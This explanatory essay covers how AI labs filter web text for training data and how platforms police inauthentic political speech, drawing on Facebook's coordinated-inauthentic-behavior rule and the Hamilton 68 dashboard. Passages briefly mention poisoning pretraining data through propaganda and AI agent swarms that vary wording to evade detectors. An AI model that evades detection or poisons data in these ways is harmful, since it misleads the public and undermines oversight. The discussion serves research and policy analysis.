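# Filtering inauthentic speech from AI training data, and when it becomes a choice of political truth

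## How text is kept out of a model's training data, and what makes speech inauthentic

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text, called its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web. The long first stage of training, called pretraining, uses the whole corpus. The later stages, called post-training, use far smaller sets of examples to shape how the model answers. The companies and institutes that build these models (AI labs) keep only a small part of the web and discard the rest with filters, which are any rules or programs that keep text out of the corpus.

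Most filtering is apolitical and removes spam, pornography, broken pages and duplicates. Some of the web's text comes from covert influence operations, in which a government, party or company poses as ordinary members of the public, and hardly anyone objects when a lab removes it. But the same tools can also remove what real people sincerely think, and a model learns little about views that are left out of its training data.

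### From a web page to the corpus

Suppose a small-town blogger writes a post against a planned wind farm, and a few readers comment on it. If the post reaches an AI lab, it does so through an archive, usually Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose software visits web pages and stores copies that anyone can download. Its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages. The blog's owner is the first to decide whether the post can be collected, and can prevent it by blocking crawlers.

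The archive holds each page's full code, but training a model requires only the words. Extraction software follows written rules to find the main text. It keeps the post, and often the comments, and discards the rest, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists as boilerplate, navigation and "non-content elements". The text is a small fraction of the data. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that, after compression, the full page records fill 82.7 tebibytes and the plain text fills 5.7.

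For the steps after that, the fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The institute's engineers started from 252.6 billion documents from crawls between 2013 and 2024, many of them repeat visits to the same page. They looked first at addresses, and dropped every page whose web address contained a banned word from lists that earlier teams had drawn up. This cost just under 1 percent of the documents. (The share varies: an extended blocklist in *CuraWeb* (2026), a similar corpus, removed 5.5 percent.)

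*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the origin of one of the lists. Engineers took 4.6 million blocked sites from a list that universities used. Nearly all were pornography sites, and 390 were listed under hate and racism. The engineers tested the list on 832 million pages and checked by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 times. They removed the pop culture news sites and blogging platforms they found this way. A small site listed by mistake would have stayed on the list, because it would have matched too few pages to be checked.

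The next step applies written rules to the text itself, removing pages that are very short or very long, have too few letters or contain too much repetition. These crude tests account for most of the removals. For Olmo 3, the length rule removed 40 percent of the documents, odd symbols 22 percent and repetition 13 percent. People choose the thresholds, and software applies them to pages that nobody reads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a more careful process, in which software proposes rules and engineers look at the documents each rule would remove and keep before they adopt it.

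The first trained classifier in the Olmo 3 sequence detects language. A classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to sort documents. This one scores each page for English, and the filter removes pages that score below 0.65. By this point, 38.7 billion documents remained.

The next step is deduplication, which keeps one document from each set of copies. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, the software cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, counts the runs that two documents share, and divides by the number that occur in either. Olmo 3's engineers aimed to catch pairs for which this ratio, the Jaccard similarity, was at least 0.8, and kept the most recently crawled version. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across pages. Together these passes reduced the pool to 9.7 billion documents. Deduplication follows a rule and does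 not judge content. It leaves one copy of the wind farm post whether a hundred residents copied it to their own pages because they agreed with it or one lobbyist put it on a hundred pages.

The next step is the first to judge the post's quality. A classifier scores every document by how closely it resembles examples that the engineers picked as good text. For Olmo 3, these examples were answers to questions and conversations with chatbots, which the classifier learned to tell apart from a sample of ordinary web pages. A patient explanation of how turbines work would probably score higher than an angry post about them, though no one wrote a rule for this. Reflection's engineers instead prompted a large language model to label documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on several hundred thousand of those labels. They kept the top-scoring 45 percent of their remaining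 English web text.

People choose the examples, the prompt and the cut-off, but the classifier's score determines whether each page is kept, without an explanation. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers' values enter a model partly through how they define quality, and researchers have found that quality filtering removes some political views. Labs differ in how far they trust such scores. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that engineers cleaned mostly with written rules to avoid "model-induced bias", while the pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) has a separate classifier for "sensitive content".

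Last, engineers set the proportions of each topic. Another classifier sorted Olmo 3's pages into 24 topics, including politics. The engineers trained many tiny models on different blends of topics, tested them on mathematics, programming and question answering, and calculated which blend should score best. That blend was weighted heavily towards science and software. Within topics, they favoured pages with high quality scores and repeated some of them up to seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. The share of political text in such a corpus depends partly on how much it helps with test questions, even if nobody considered politics when choosing the blend.

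### What makes speech inauthentic

None of these steps tests whether the blogger is who she appears to be. Inauthentic speech deceives its audience about who is speaking or how many people hold the view, whether or not the words are true. Its best-known form is astroturfing, in which a hidden organiser makes a campaign look like a grassroots movement. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes astroturfing as hiding the "who" and the "why" of a message, so that one actor passes for many people with opinions of their own. The most familiar attempt to police such deception is Facebook's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning groups of accounts or pages that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The content itself can be harmless. *Keeping it Authentic* (2024) recounts how Russian operators with fake social media accounts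 also complained about Mondays and chatted about television to win sympathy for their invented personas.

Much speech that arouses the same suspicion doesn't deceive anyone in this way. A nurse who writes about her hospital under a pen name is anonymous, but readers can tell that the name is a pseudonym, and she really is a nurse. An account that posts earthquake readings from a sensor is automated, but it is labeled as a bot. The BBC World Service takes money from the British government but broadcasts under its own name, whereas a government article under a local newspaper's byline would mislead readers about its source. A man who posts under his own name that NASA staged the moon landings is wrong, but his post is authentic.

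Paid speech can be open about its source, as when a campaign advertisement names its sponsor, but hired posters who pass for volunteers hide theirs. *Trend Alert* (Jakesch, 2021) contrasts the people Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign hired to post its messages, until Twitter suspended their accounts, with party supporters in India who also posted on an organiser's cue but whose support was genuine.

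*Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, a 2020 paper on how to classify them, argues that there is no clean line between authentic and inauthentic, because a person who attends church without believing in God is inauthentic too, and people open second accounts for fun. The definition above avoids part of this objection because it concerns the identity and number of the speakers, not their sincerity. Someone with one account for gardening and another for politics deceives nobody until both accounts join the same argument as strangers who happen to agree. It will still sometimes take judgment to decide when a persona becomes a deception.

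Astroturfed messages are harder to filter because real people pass them on. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) noted that many of those who spread a successful one may be legitimate users fooled by the original fake accounts. Their posts are authentic even when they repeat a fake account's sentence, so a filter that matches the sentence will remove authentic posts along with inauthentic ones.

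Inauthentic speech can mislead readers even when its claim is true, because agreement counts as evidence only so far as it is independent. Suppose someone with no opinion hears that the wind farm will lower house prices, and suppose each neighbour is right about such things six times in ten. One neighbour's word moves the odds from even to 3 to 2. Ten neighbours who made up their minds separately multiply the odds by 3/2 ten times, to about 58 to 1, or 98 percent. If all ten accounts belong to one person, the correct figure is still 3 to 2, or 60 percent. A listener who mistakes them for ten neighbours will be nearly certain without good reason, even if house prices do fall, and ten accounts could have made a false claim just as convincing. The campaign also misrepresents how many residents object, which a local councillor may want to know.

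Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the wisdom of crowds "depends critically on independence between judgments". Texts in a training corpus can also falsely appear independent. Deduplication catches copies that keep most of the wording, but ten rewritten versions of one text pass as ten documents, and a model trains on all of them.

Falsity is a different ground for removal, because showing that the claim is false means settling the argument about house prices, whereas showing that one person runs ten accounts takes evidence about the accounts. In a statement quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), Facebook said that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and that it acts on behavior, not on who the actors are or what they say. Schroeder and colleagues recommend the same focus because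 it avoids the role of a "central arbiter of truth", though they add that professional fact-checkers have proved remarkably accurate. Focusing on behavior still involves political judgment. Jakesch says of the Indian campaigns that any policy requires a view of what counts as legitimate political participation, and that this view varies with the person judging. But the focus on behavior has a real advantage if someone has the account records, because two people who disagree about the wind farm can look at them and agree that one man wrote all ten posts.

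### How a corpus differs from a platform

AI labs mostly lack the account data that platforms use to detect inauthentic speech. A platform can see when each account logs in, from which device and network, and which other accounts act in step with it. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detection generally relies on finding accounts whose activity is so similar that they are statistically unlikely to be independent. Web archives never held the login records, and text extraction removes much of what the page did show about its author. The lab is left with the words, the web address and the date of the crawl. From these it can tell that an article appears on a hundred sites, but seldom who put it there. It must either use outside investigators' lists of suspect sites or filter by wording, and filtering by wording is already close to judging views.

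Even the platforms' evidence may weaken. The same authors expect groups of AI agents that vary their wording and posting times to evade older detectors. However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Badji and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are operating on a large scale.

The blogger would not be told that her writing had been filtered out. A platform that takes down a post can tell its author about the removal and the reason for it, and she can complain. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing is in these corpora do not know it is there. It would be no easier for them to discover that it was missing. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, but that list covers publishers who asked to leave, not pages that a lab rejected.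 A false positive (authentic text that a filter wrongly marks as inauthentic) can go unreported forever, because the author is the only person with a motive to report it and does not know it happened.

Even if she does find out, a lab cannot put her page back into the corpus of a model that has finished training, whereas a platform can restore her account. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's engineers fixed their training text and its order before the first step, and during the run they could change only the part still to come. Graf and colleagues note that when harmful text gets in, repair may likewise mean retraining from scratch. Later training can add to a model's knowledge, and a chatbot may look pages up on the web as it answers, but the lab can correct the original omission only in its next model.

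By then the omission may have spread. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a model whose developers used several existing web corpora, including Olmo 3's, and kept the original quality filters. A lab that does this inherits another lab's exclusions and may never have seen the excluded pages.

### Neutrality and legitimacy

A lab accused of bias might reply that its filter is neutral in aim, meaning that it never selects text for its political view. Neutrality of effect is a stricter standard, which requires the filter to leave the balance of political views in the corpus unchanged. The rule against repetition has no political aim, but if one side in the wind farm dispute does most of its writing on forums full of recurring slogans, the rule removes more of that side's text than the other's.

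A filter is neutral in effect if it preserves the political balance of the data. This is hard to achieve or even define, because it requires a starting balance to preserve. The raw crawl is an odd baseline because it reflects who publishes a lot and which site owners block crawlers, and an influence operation that posts in bulk has already skewed it. Removing the operation's text changes the crawl's balance but arguably restores the earlier one. It is easier to make a filter neutral in aim, meaning that it isn't intended to favor a side, but outsiders can hardly check this because they see neither the discarded pages nor the developers' motives.

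Some shift in the balance is therefore likely whatever a lab intends, and somebody will object to it. A decision is legitimate when the way it was made gives even people who disagree with it a reason to accept it. A football team can accept a penalty it thinks is wrong if the referee applied known rules and has no ties to the other team. A decision can also be correct without being legitimate. If a lab's owner removed exactly the right pages on a private whim, people who disagreed would have no reason to trust the next removal.

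When does removing inauthentic speech from training data become a choice of political truth that a lab makes on behalf of its users? What rules would the lab have to write, what complaints would it have to hear, and what figures would it have to publish to give people disadvantaged by a filter reason to accept it? The answers depend largely on whether the lab can establish deception without first deciding who is right about the wind farm, and on who finds out when it gets this wrong.

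## Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook set out to remove deceptive political campaigns without taking sides in their politics. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, had used Facebook and other platforms to influence the election. According to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021), the platforms generally had no clear policies against such operations at the time. As late as April 2018, Facebook removed a batch of pages and accounts solely because the agency controlled them, a reason that could apply only to a known offender. By July, it had a rule that could apply to anyone and the account records to enforce it.

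### From the 2018 wording to the current one

Facebook (2018) first used the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" on July 31, 2018, to explain why it had removed 32 pages and accounts. The offence was to create a network of accounts that misled others about who its operators were or what they were doing. In Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek reports that the company nearly chose "coordinated inauthentic activity" but rejected it because of the acronym CIA. She argues that nobody really knows what "coordinated inauthentic behavior" means.

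Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, made a video in December 2018 to explain the rule. He described pages or people working together rather than networks of accounts, but the offence was the same. François and douek found the video of little help because it mostly showed dots on a whiteboard with lines between them. Neither 2018 version of the rule required a fake account, so on paper, ten real people who hid that someone was paying them to agree could have broken it.

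That changed in October 2019, when Gleicher announced in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that a domestic campaign would count as coordinated inauthentic behavior when fake accounts were "central to the operation". Facebook would then remove every account directly involved, including authentic ones. For foreign campaigns, and campaigns that a government ran against its own citizens, Facebook would also remove everything else that the people and organisations behind them had on the platform. Lesser deceptions, such as spam and fake likes for profit, became plain "inauthentic behavior", which might bring only a warning or reduced distribution.

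Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes the current rule with a log of earlier versions. One earlier version made the test harder to meet by requiring that operators, besides relying on fake accounts, use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic, pursue a strategic objective, and mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The current version, *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops the last two conditions, so an operation need not concern public debate. It also replaces fake accounts with "false identities", which seems to cover a genuine account that someone has bought or borrowed to pretend to be someone else.

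Older versions of Facebook's general ban on inauthentic behavior prohibited misleading people about the popularity of content, as well as about who was behind it. The current, shorter version mentions identity and origin but not popularity. Posing as a crowd of invented people still breaks the rule, and the company's spam rules may cover some other ways of misleading people about how many others agree.

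### Why Facebook judged behavior

Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) wrote in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* that the stories and opinions on deceptive pages often look just like legitimate political debate, so the company had to look at how the operators behaved, for instance whether they used fake accounts or posted spam. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, Gleicher (2019) also cited behavior as the reason for removing two Russian networks. In October 2019 he said that most of the content in such campaigns "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from an authentic audience.

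If Facebook removes a fake voter's post but would allow the same post from a real voter, the reason must be the deception. An investigator can establish the deception, and Facebook can enforce its rule, without judging the post or knowing who was behind it or what they wanted. In the July 2018 announcement, Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, wrote that the company would not comment on governments' political motives because it lacked the information to judge them.

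Ignoring content also gave Facebook an answer to its critics. Kalenský, writing for Disinfo Portal, observed that a platform that does so can dismiss the charge that it acts as a "Ministry of Truth". The defence is reasonable up to a point. The rule is meant to be neutral, and if one party's supporters lose more accounts because they ran more fake ones, they have little reason to complain.

The same argument poses a problem for an AI lab, which has only the text to judge by. A classifier trained on examples of inauthentic text may well learn to recognise the opinions expressed in it instead of the deception.

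### A counter-protest with a fake host

Facebook faced a hard case on the day it announced the rule. One of the pages it removed, Resisters, posted feminist and anti-Trump messages and had created an event called "No Unite the Right 2 - DC", a protest against a far-right rally due in Washington that August. The people behind the page had persuaded the administrators of five legitimate pages to co-host the event, and these pages posted information about transport and materials. About 2,600 users had marked themselves interested, and more than 600 had said they would go. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, an analysis by a research group that works with Facebook, identified Resisters as the main organiser and raised no suspicion that the other hosts were fake.

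The evidence against Resisters came from account records. An Internet Research Agency account that Facebook had disabled in 2017 had shared one of the page's events, and an agency account had been an administrator of the page for seven minutes. These links led investigators to the other fake accounts, but Facebook did not think they were strong enough to blame the agency. Facebook disabled the page and the event, contacted the five co-hosts, and began telling users who had signed up for the event what had happened.

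The activists were angry, and one organiser told The Washington Post, "It's almost like Facebook has a disinformation campaign against us" (quoted in Silverman 2018). Silverman objected that hundreds of people had signed up sincerely and that several of the event's administrators were real people who cared how it turned out. In *The Media Is Giving Facebook a Free Pass to Shut Down Activists*, Lazare and Tveten reported a similar complaint from an anti-fascist coalition and criticised the press for repeating Facebook's account.

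Facebook had good grounds for removing the page, since its followers were wrong about who ran it. Its grounds for removing the event were weaker, because by the end of July most of the people promoting the protest were who they said they were and opposed the rally for their own reasons. Facebook could have removed the fake host and left the event to the other five hosts. The 2018 definition covered the deception but gave no guidance on what to do with the authentic speech connected to it.

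### Political pages run for money

On October 11, 2018, less than a month before the US midterm elections, Facebook removed 559 pages and 251 accounts. Most originated in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Removes 559 Pages, 251 Accounts Spreading U.S. Misinformation*. One, the conservative meme page Nation in Distress, had more than three million followers. The operators were mostly after money. Gleicher and Rodriguez described how they used fake accounts, or several accounts under the same name, to post the same links in dozens of groups and to like and share their own posts. The links led to websites full of advertisements, and the operators used political material of any slant that would attract an audience.

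Campaign groups also ask their members to post the same link. Gleicher and Rodriguez acknowledged this, and answered that legitimate groups are "upfront about who they are". This test distinguishes a charity appeal from a ring of fake accounts, but it is less useful for a man who runs five political pages for the advertising income, believes most of what he posts, and doesn't mention that he runs them all. His readers overestimate how many independent sources agree, but he may sincerely hold the opinions, and so may the readers who share them.

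The removals also renewed an argument about bias. Washington Free Beacon's *Facebook Announces Removal of More Than 250 Accounts, 500 Pages* reported both the company's insistence that it had acted on behavior and conservatives' existing complaints, including that it had suppressed right-leaning outlets in its trending news section. Facebook's announcement could not settle the matter because it did not match pages to offences. Facebook said only that "many" operators had done one thing and "others" another. A follower of Nation in Distress could not tell from the announcement whether the page had used fake accounts or had just posted too much.

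The announcement also grouped the rule against spam with the rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior. François and douek think the distinction matters a great deal, because a platform usually publishes a description of a campaign it classifies as an influence operation but only includes a campaign it classifies as spam in a total. The platform's choice of label therefore determines how much the public can check.

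### Paid teenagers and invented voters

In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative student organisation Turning Point USA, had paid teenagers in Arizona, some of them minors, to post political messages. According to The Daily Beast's *Turning Point Hired Arizona Teens to Flood Social Media*, they made thousands of identical posts on their own accounts, including "Don't trust Dr. Fauci" and warnings that postal voting would lead to fraud. Facebook and Twitter suspended some of the accounts. In a statement carried by Fox News, the group objected that this was "sincere political activism".

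Facebook then investigated, and in October it banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that had run the campaign. Facebook's final count was 202 Facebook accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts (Facebook, 2020). CNN reported that many of the profiles used stock photographs and posed as right-leaning Americans, and in 2018 some had posed as left-leaning ones. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown Linked to U.S. Political Consultancy* found that the vast majority of the network's content was fairly standard advocacy, but much of the seemingly spontaneous commentary came from invented people.

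Sources disagree about whether the teenagers in the campaign used fake accounts, which is the fact that matters most under the rule. The Daily Beast describes them posting from their own accounts, while the Stanford researchers write that they appeared to be using fake ones. Facebook said in a later report, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), that the firm had recruited teenagers "to pose as unaffiliated voters". A teenager who supports Trump and is paid to post under her own name deceives readers about why she is posting and who wrote the words, but not about who she is. The 2018 wording could have covered her, but after 2019 Facebook needed fake accounts to be central to the operation, and the accounts of the invented voters met that requirement.

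Without them, her conduct is hard to distinguish from ordinary campaigning, or from what Michael Bloomberg's campaign had hired people to do earlier that year. The communication researcher Shannon McGregor argued in WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* that platforms respond differently each time supporters organise to push a message, and sometimes do not respond at all. She considered this inconsistency a danger to elections and to the platforms' credibility.

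Facebook did not ban the client, Turning Point USA. When reporters asked Gleicher about the group, he said the company would act if it saw evidence of other deceptive networks, CyberScoop reported. Turning Point told The Hill that the findings did not concern the nonprofit Turning Point USA, although Facebook had named it.

Rally Forge had also deceived voters in 2018, when it placed advertisements in the name of America Progress Now, a left-wing group that did not exist, urging progressives to vote for Green Party candidates instead of Democrats. Techdirt (2022), drawing on an investigation by The Guardian, reports that Facebook knew who was behind the advertisements when it decided that they broke no rule. A member of its civic integrity team had called them "very inauthentic". In Raw Story's *Facebook knowingly allowed GOP-linked 'troll farm' to place deceptive ads*, Sophie Zhang, a former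 employee turned whistleblower, explains that Facebook had no policy against pretending to be a group that did not exist.

This is hard to reconcile with a rule against misleading people about who you are. Perhaps a single advertiser did not count as a network. But the advertisements were a clearer case of inauthentic speech than anything the real teenagers may have posted under their own names, and Facebook had the records to prove it.

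### Reserved seats in Tulsa, and a dispute about degrees

In June 2020 a grandmother in Iowa posted a TikTok video that inspired young people to reserve seats they didn't intend to use at a Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They wanted to inflate the campaign's expectations and spoil its data. Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and advised each other on getting extra phone numbers to register with false details. Many seats stayed empty, though it is uncertain how much the prank contributed.

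In her *Slate* essay, douek asked what people would have thought if QAnon conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Biden rally, or if young Russians had signed up for American protests. Gleicher replied on Twitter that the prank would not have met Facebook's definition because the participants had not used fake accounts and had misled people outside the platform, not its users. Facebook had no removal decision to make, since most of the activity took place elsewhere.

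His answer passes her test, because it would be the same for QAnon supporters who used their own accounts. It passes by disregarding that the participants coordinated, hid what they were doing and gave false details to a political campaign. None of this counted, because the people they fooled were not Facebook users at the time.

She gave the example of fourteen large Facebook pages that presented themselves as independent but sent readers to The Daily Wire, a conservative site, by publishing the same articles at the same moment with the same text. Gleicher replied that the company reserved the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for the most egregious violations, and that these accounts were not fake. Months later, Facebook admitted that the pages had broken a different rule, on paid content. The New York Times had reported that Facebook held back for fear of seeming biased against conservatives,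 which Facebook disputes.

From such cases, douek concluded that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree", and that deciding where either begins is "far from a value-free judgment call". A platform has to decide how many accounts make a network, and whether misstating your location or financial ties is enough to make you inauthentic. Almost everyone who posts about politics tries to get the post seen, and most organisers ask others to help. She wanted platforms to publish their definitions before enforcing them, and the public to debate where the lines should go. Platforms usually reply that published rules are easier to evade. She granted that this might be true, but thought they had given it too much weight.

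The two argued about the term again on a 2021 podcast, introduced in *Coordinating Inauthentic Behavior With Facebook's Head of Security Policy* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2021). Gleicher argued that the term refers to an especially troubling kind of influence operation and was never meant to cover everything that is coordinated and a bit inauthentic.

A rule can turn on a matter of degree without being arbitrary. A speed limit works because drivers know the limit and a camera can measure their speed. Facebook's fake-account requirement is meant to provide a similarly clear test, since political opponents will agree on whether an account is fake much more often than on whether a campaign is healthy. Gleicher has the stronger argument on this point. Thiele (2025), whose paper is summarised in the research review *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, proposes looking for manipulative intent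 instead, since deception and manipulation are different. That distinction is correct, but intent is harder to prove than a false name, and people tend to attribute it to their opponents.

Only Facebook sees the records it uses to enforce the rule, so outsiders can't dispute its findings the way drivers, who can see the speed limit, can dispute a reading. Facebook also chooses where to look. François and douek give the example of France, whose government sent Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were running a deceptive network there. Facebook removed the French network too, so the rule worked as intended, but a government's tips can still influence which operations the company finds first.

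Outsiders also cannot easily use patterns of posting in place of the account records. *Towards a New Typology for 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour'* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a 2024 talk in which the researcher Richard Rogers reported that influence operations and large media organisations can leave the same traces of activity. An AI lab that looked for identical text appearing on many sites at once would find newspaper chains as well as troll farms.

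### From fake accounts to real people

After a crowd of Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook staff concluded that the company's focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection. Their conclusion appears in a leaked internal report described by Columbia Journalism Review.

In September 2021, Gleicher (2021) announced a policy against "coordinated social harm" in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*. It applies to networks of "primarily authentic users" who organise to break Facebook's rules repeatedly and cause harm on or off the platform. Facebook reasoned that removing individual posts is not enough, because a tightly organised group can do more damage than each post would suggest. Reuters described the change as extending to real users the tactics that Facebook's security teams had developed against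 fake ones.

The first target was Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. DW's *Facebook deletes accounts of German anti-lockdown group* (2021) reports that Facebook removed nearly 150 accounts, pages and groups. Facebook also blocked users from sharing the network's websites, but it did not ban all Querdenken content. Gleicher wrote that the network's members had used real and duplicate accounts to promote the idea that the restrictions were part of a plan to take away citizens' freedoms. He said they had repeatedly posted health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence, and had typically presented violence as the way to overturn the restrictions.

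The new policy still required coordination, as the 2018 definition had, but it replaced deception with a breach of Facebook's content rules. It could therefore apply to the Querdenken organisers even if they were open about who they were and what they were doing. One of the content rules, on harmful health misinformation, requires Facebook to decide which medical claims are false, so the company could no longer say that it judged behavior and not content. Facebook may still have been right, particularly about the incitement to violence, but it had to justify the removal by what people had said.

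Amélie Heldt raised legal difficulties with the removals in *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (Verfassungsblog, 2021). German law does not forbid spreading false information or conspiracy theories as such. Neither the law nor Facebook's terms had included the category of coordinated social harm before the company used it. Facebook also penalised people partly for belonging to a network, whereas Heldt would have wanted case-by-case decisions. She wondered about the timing too, days before a federal election. But she conceded that the network had already broken several older rules, and that the removals looked fairly proportionate because the company had limited them.

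The following month, François and douek noted that Facebook had still not added the policy to its published Community Standards or defined "social" or "harm." David Agranovich, who directed the company's work on disrupting threats, acknowledged the risk to ordinary movements. According to SpaceDaily, he told reporters that Facebook had to be careful to distinguish people who come together "organically" for social change from networks that cause harm. Because Facebook no longer needs to find fake accounts before it acts, that distinction depends heavily on the company's view of the cause.

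### Authentic groups caught up in an operation

Meta's current policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior, as written, is more lenient towards uninvolved people than the 2019 version. When the operators of a deceptive network also create, control or infiltrate a page or group that represents authentic people, Meta "may" remove the operators and let the uninvolved people and their community stay. If this rule had applied in July 2018, Facebook could have removed the fake administrators of Resisters and left the counter-protest to its five real co-hosts.

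The policy allows Meta to spare a group but does not require it to. It also leaves open what counts as involvement. The five co-hosts had promoted the event and told people how to get there, so in one sense they were deeply involved in the operation, although none of them knew it existed. A fair reading would count people as involved only if they knew of the deception, but the policy's text does not include that condition.

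Users who interacted with a fake page may never find out that it was fake. Facebook's messages to people interested in the Washington protest were part of a brief experiment, and François and douek found that by 2021 no major platform routinely told users that they had interacted with an influence operation. Deceptive networks that Meta identified reached 37 million American Facebook users in 2020, mostly through reshares by accounts outside the networks, according to a 2026 study by Appel that *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* summarises.

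## Authentic speech wrongly treated as foreign manipulation or falsehood

Facebook could link the Resisters page to a known Russian account because it had the account records. Researchers outside the platforms who looked for Russian influence in 2017 had only public posts, so they inferred who was behind an account from what it shared and which other accounts it resembled. An AI lab has to do much the same. Between 2017 and 2021, such inferences, and in one case a ruling on a scientific question, led researchers and platforms to treat real people's speech as manipulation or falsehood.

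### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a bipartisan think tank, launched Hamilton 68, a public web page that displayed the most common hashtags, topics and links among about 600 Twitter accounts. In *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the Alliance described how its researchers chose the accounts. They started with people who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, followers of openly pro-Russian users, and apparent bots that boosted other accounts in the network. This produced thousands of accounts, which the researchers scored on how much each interacted with the rest of its group and how closely it resembled the starting accounts. They kept the most relevant.

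A real American who often shared RT's articles could score highly on these measures. The alliance acknowledged that some users might not realise they belonged to a pro-Russian network. It believed the list was at least 98 percent accurate, which left up to 12 accounts that might not belong. But it counted any account that belonged to the network as accurate, including a sincere user who shared such material. The figure didn't measure how many accounts were Russian or fake.

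The alliance kept the names secret because exposed operators would change their behavior, and because it did not want to accuse anyone wrongly. As a result, hardly anyone could check the list. Twitter could, because the dashboard had to request data about each account from Twitter's systems. In late 2017, Twitter employees used those requests to reconstruct the list. Their findings became public only in January 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and given journalists access to internal emails. One of the journalists, Matt Taibbi, published the findings in a Twitter Files thread, *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), and in a longer article of the same name for Racket News.

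Of the 644 accounts Twitter identified, 36 (5.6 percent) had registered in Russia, and many of those belonged to RT. In an interview that Consortium News published, Taibbi said others belonged to Sputnik and Russian embassies, which post under their own names. About 86 percent of the 644 were English-language accounts, and Twitter's staff thought most belonged to "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive and had little reach. Yoel Roth, who worked on foreign interference at Twitter, wrote that conclusions drawn from the dashboard would "take conversations in conservative circles on Twitter and accuse them of being Russian".

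The 5.6 percent may undercount Russian accounts, since covert operators try to hide their location. Roth (2023), in *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, recalled accounts with American names whose phone numbers traced to St Petersburg, and a more careful operator would have used a non-Russian number. Taibbi, who calls the project a scam, also chose which emails to quote. Still, Twitter had better records than anyone else, and its staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots".

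Reporters repeatedly used the dashboard to claim that Russian bots were promoting American causes. They made this claim about #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about government surveillance, and about hashtags on the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Mother Jones ran at least 14 stories based on the dashboard, and The Daily Dot acknowledged three of its own when it reported Twitter's findings. The dashboard could not support such claims because it only counted what the accounts it tracked had posted. It did not show who had started a hashtag or how far the hashtag would have spread without those accounts, and very active users post popular hashtags to gain readers.

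About six months after launching the Hamilton 68 dashboard, the Alliance for Securing Democracy tried to correct misreadings of it. *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explained that the dashboard did not "track bots", that some of the accounts were real users, and that many were outside Russia. In a fact sheet responding to Taibbi, the alliance repeated that it had analysed a network and had never called every account a bot. It said that Ukraine, Russia and Syria had dominated the dashboard on almost every day it ran. It also noted that accounts Twitter itself had tied to foreign operations had mentioned #ReleaseTheMemo more than 5,000 times, though the alliance had thought at the time that Russian-linked accounts made up a tiny part of the campaign. It added that nobody could have used its list of accounts to silence anyone, because it had never shared the list.

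Much of this defense holds up. Taibbi replied in Racket News' *Hamilton 68* that the original site had openly described its list as bots, but the original methodology named bots as only one of three groups. But the dashboard's makers had invited reporters to use it as they did. The Federalist (2023), a conservative site, quotes an early description of it as a resource for journalists to identify "Russian-sponsored information campaigns", which a list that mixes embassies, bots and sincere Americans cannot do. The alliance's accounts of its checks are also hard to reconcile. It reported a manual review of the final list in the methodology, but conceded in the fact sheet that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts".

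The people on the list did not know they were on it. Roth wanted to tell the alliance that if it did not publish the list, Twitter would, because these people had been labelled "Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". Colleagues urged caution, and Twitter went no further than giving reporters off-the-record warnings. More than five years after the launch, Taibbi began contacting people on the list. One was Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution.

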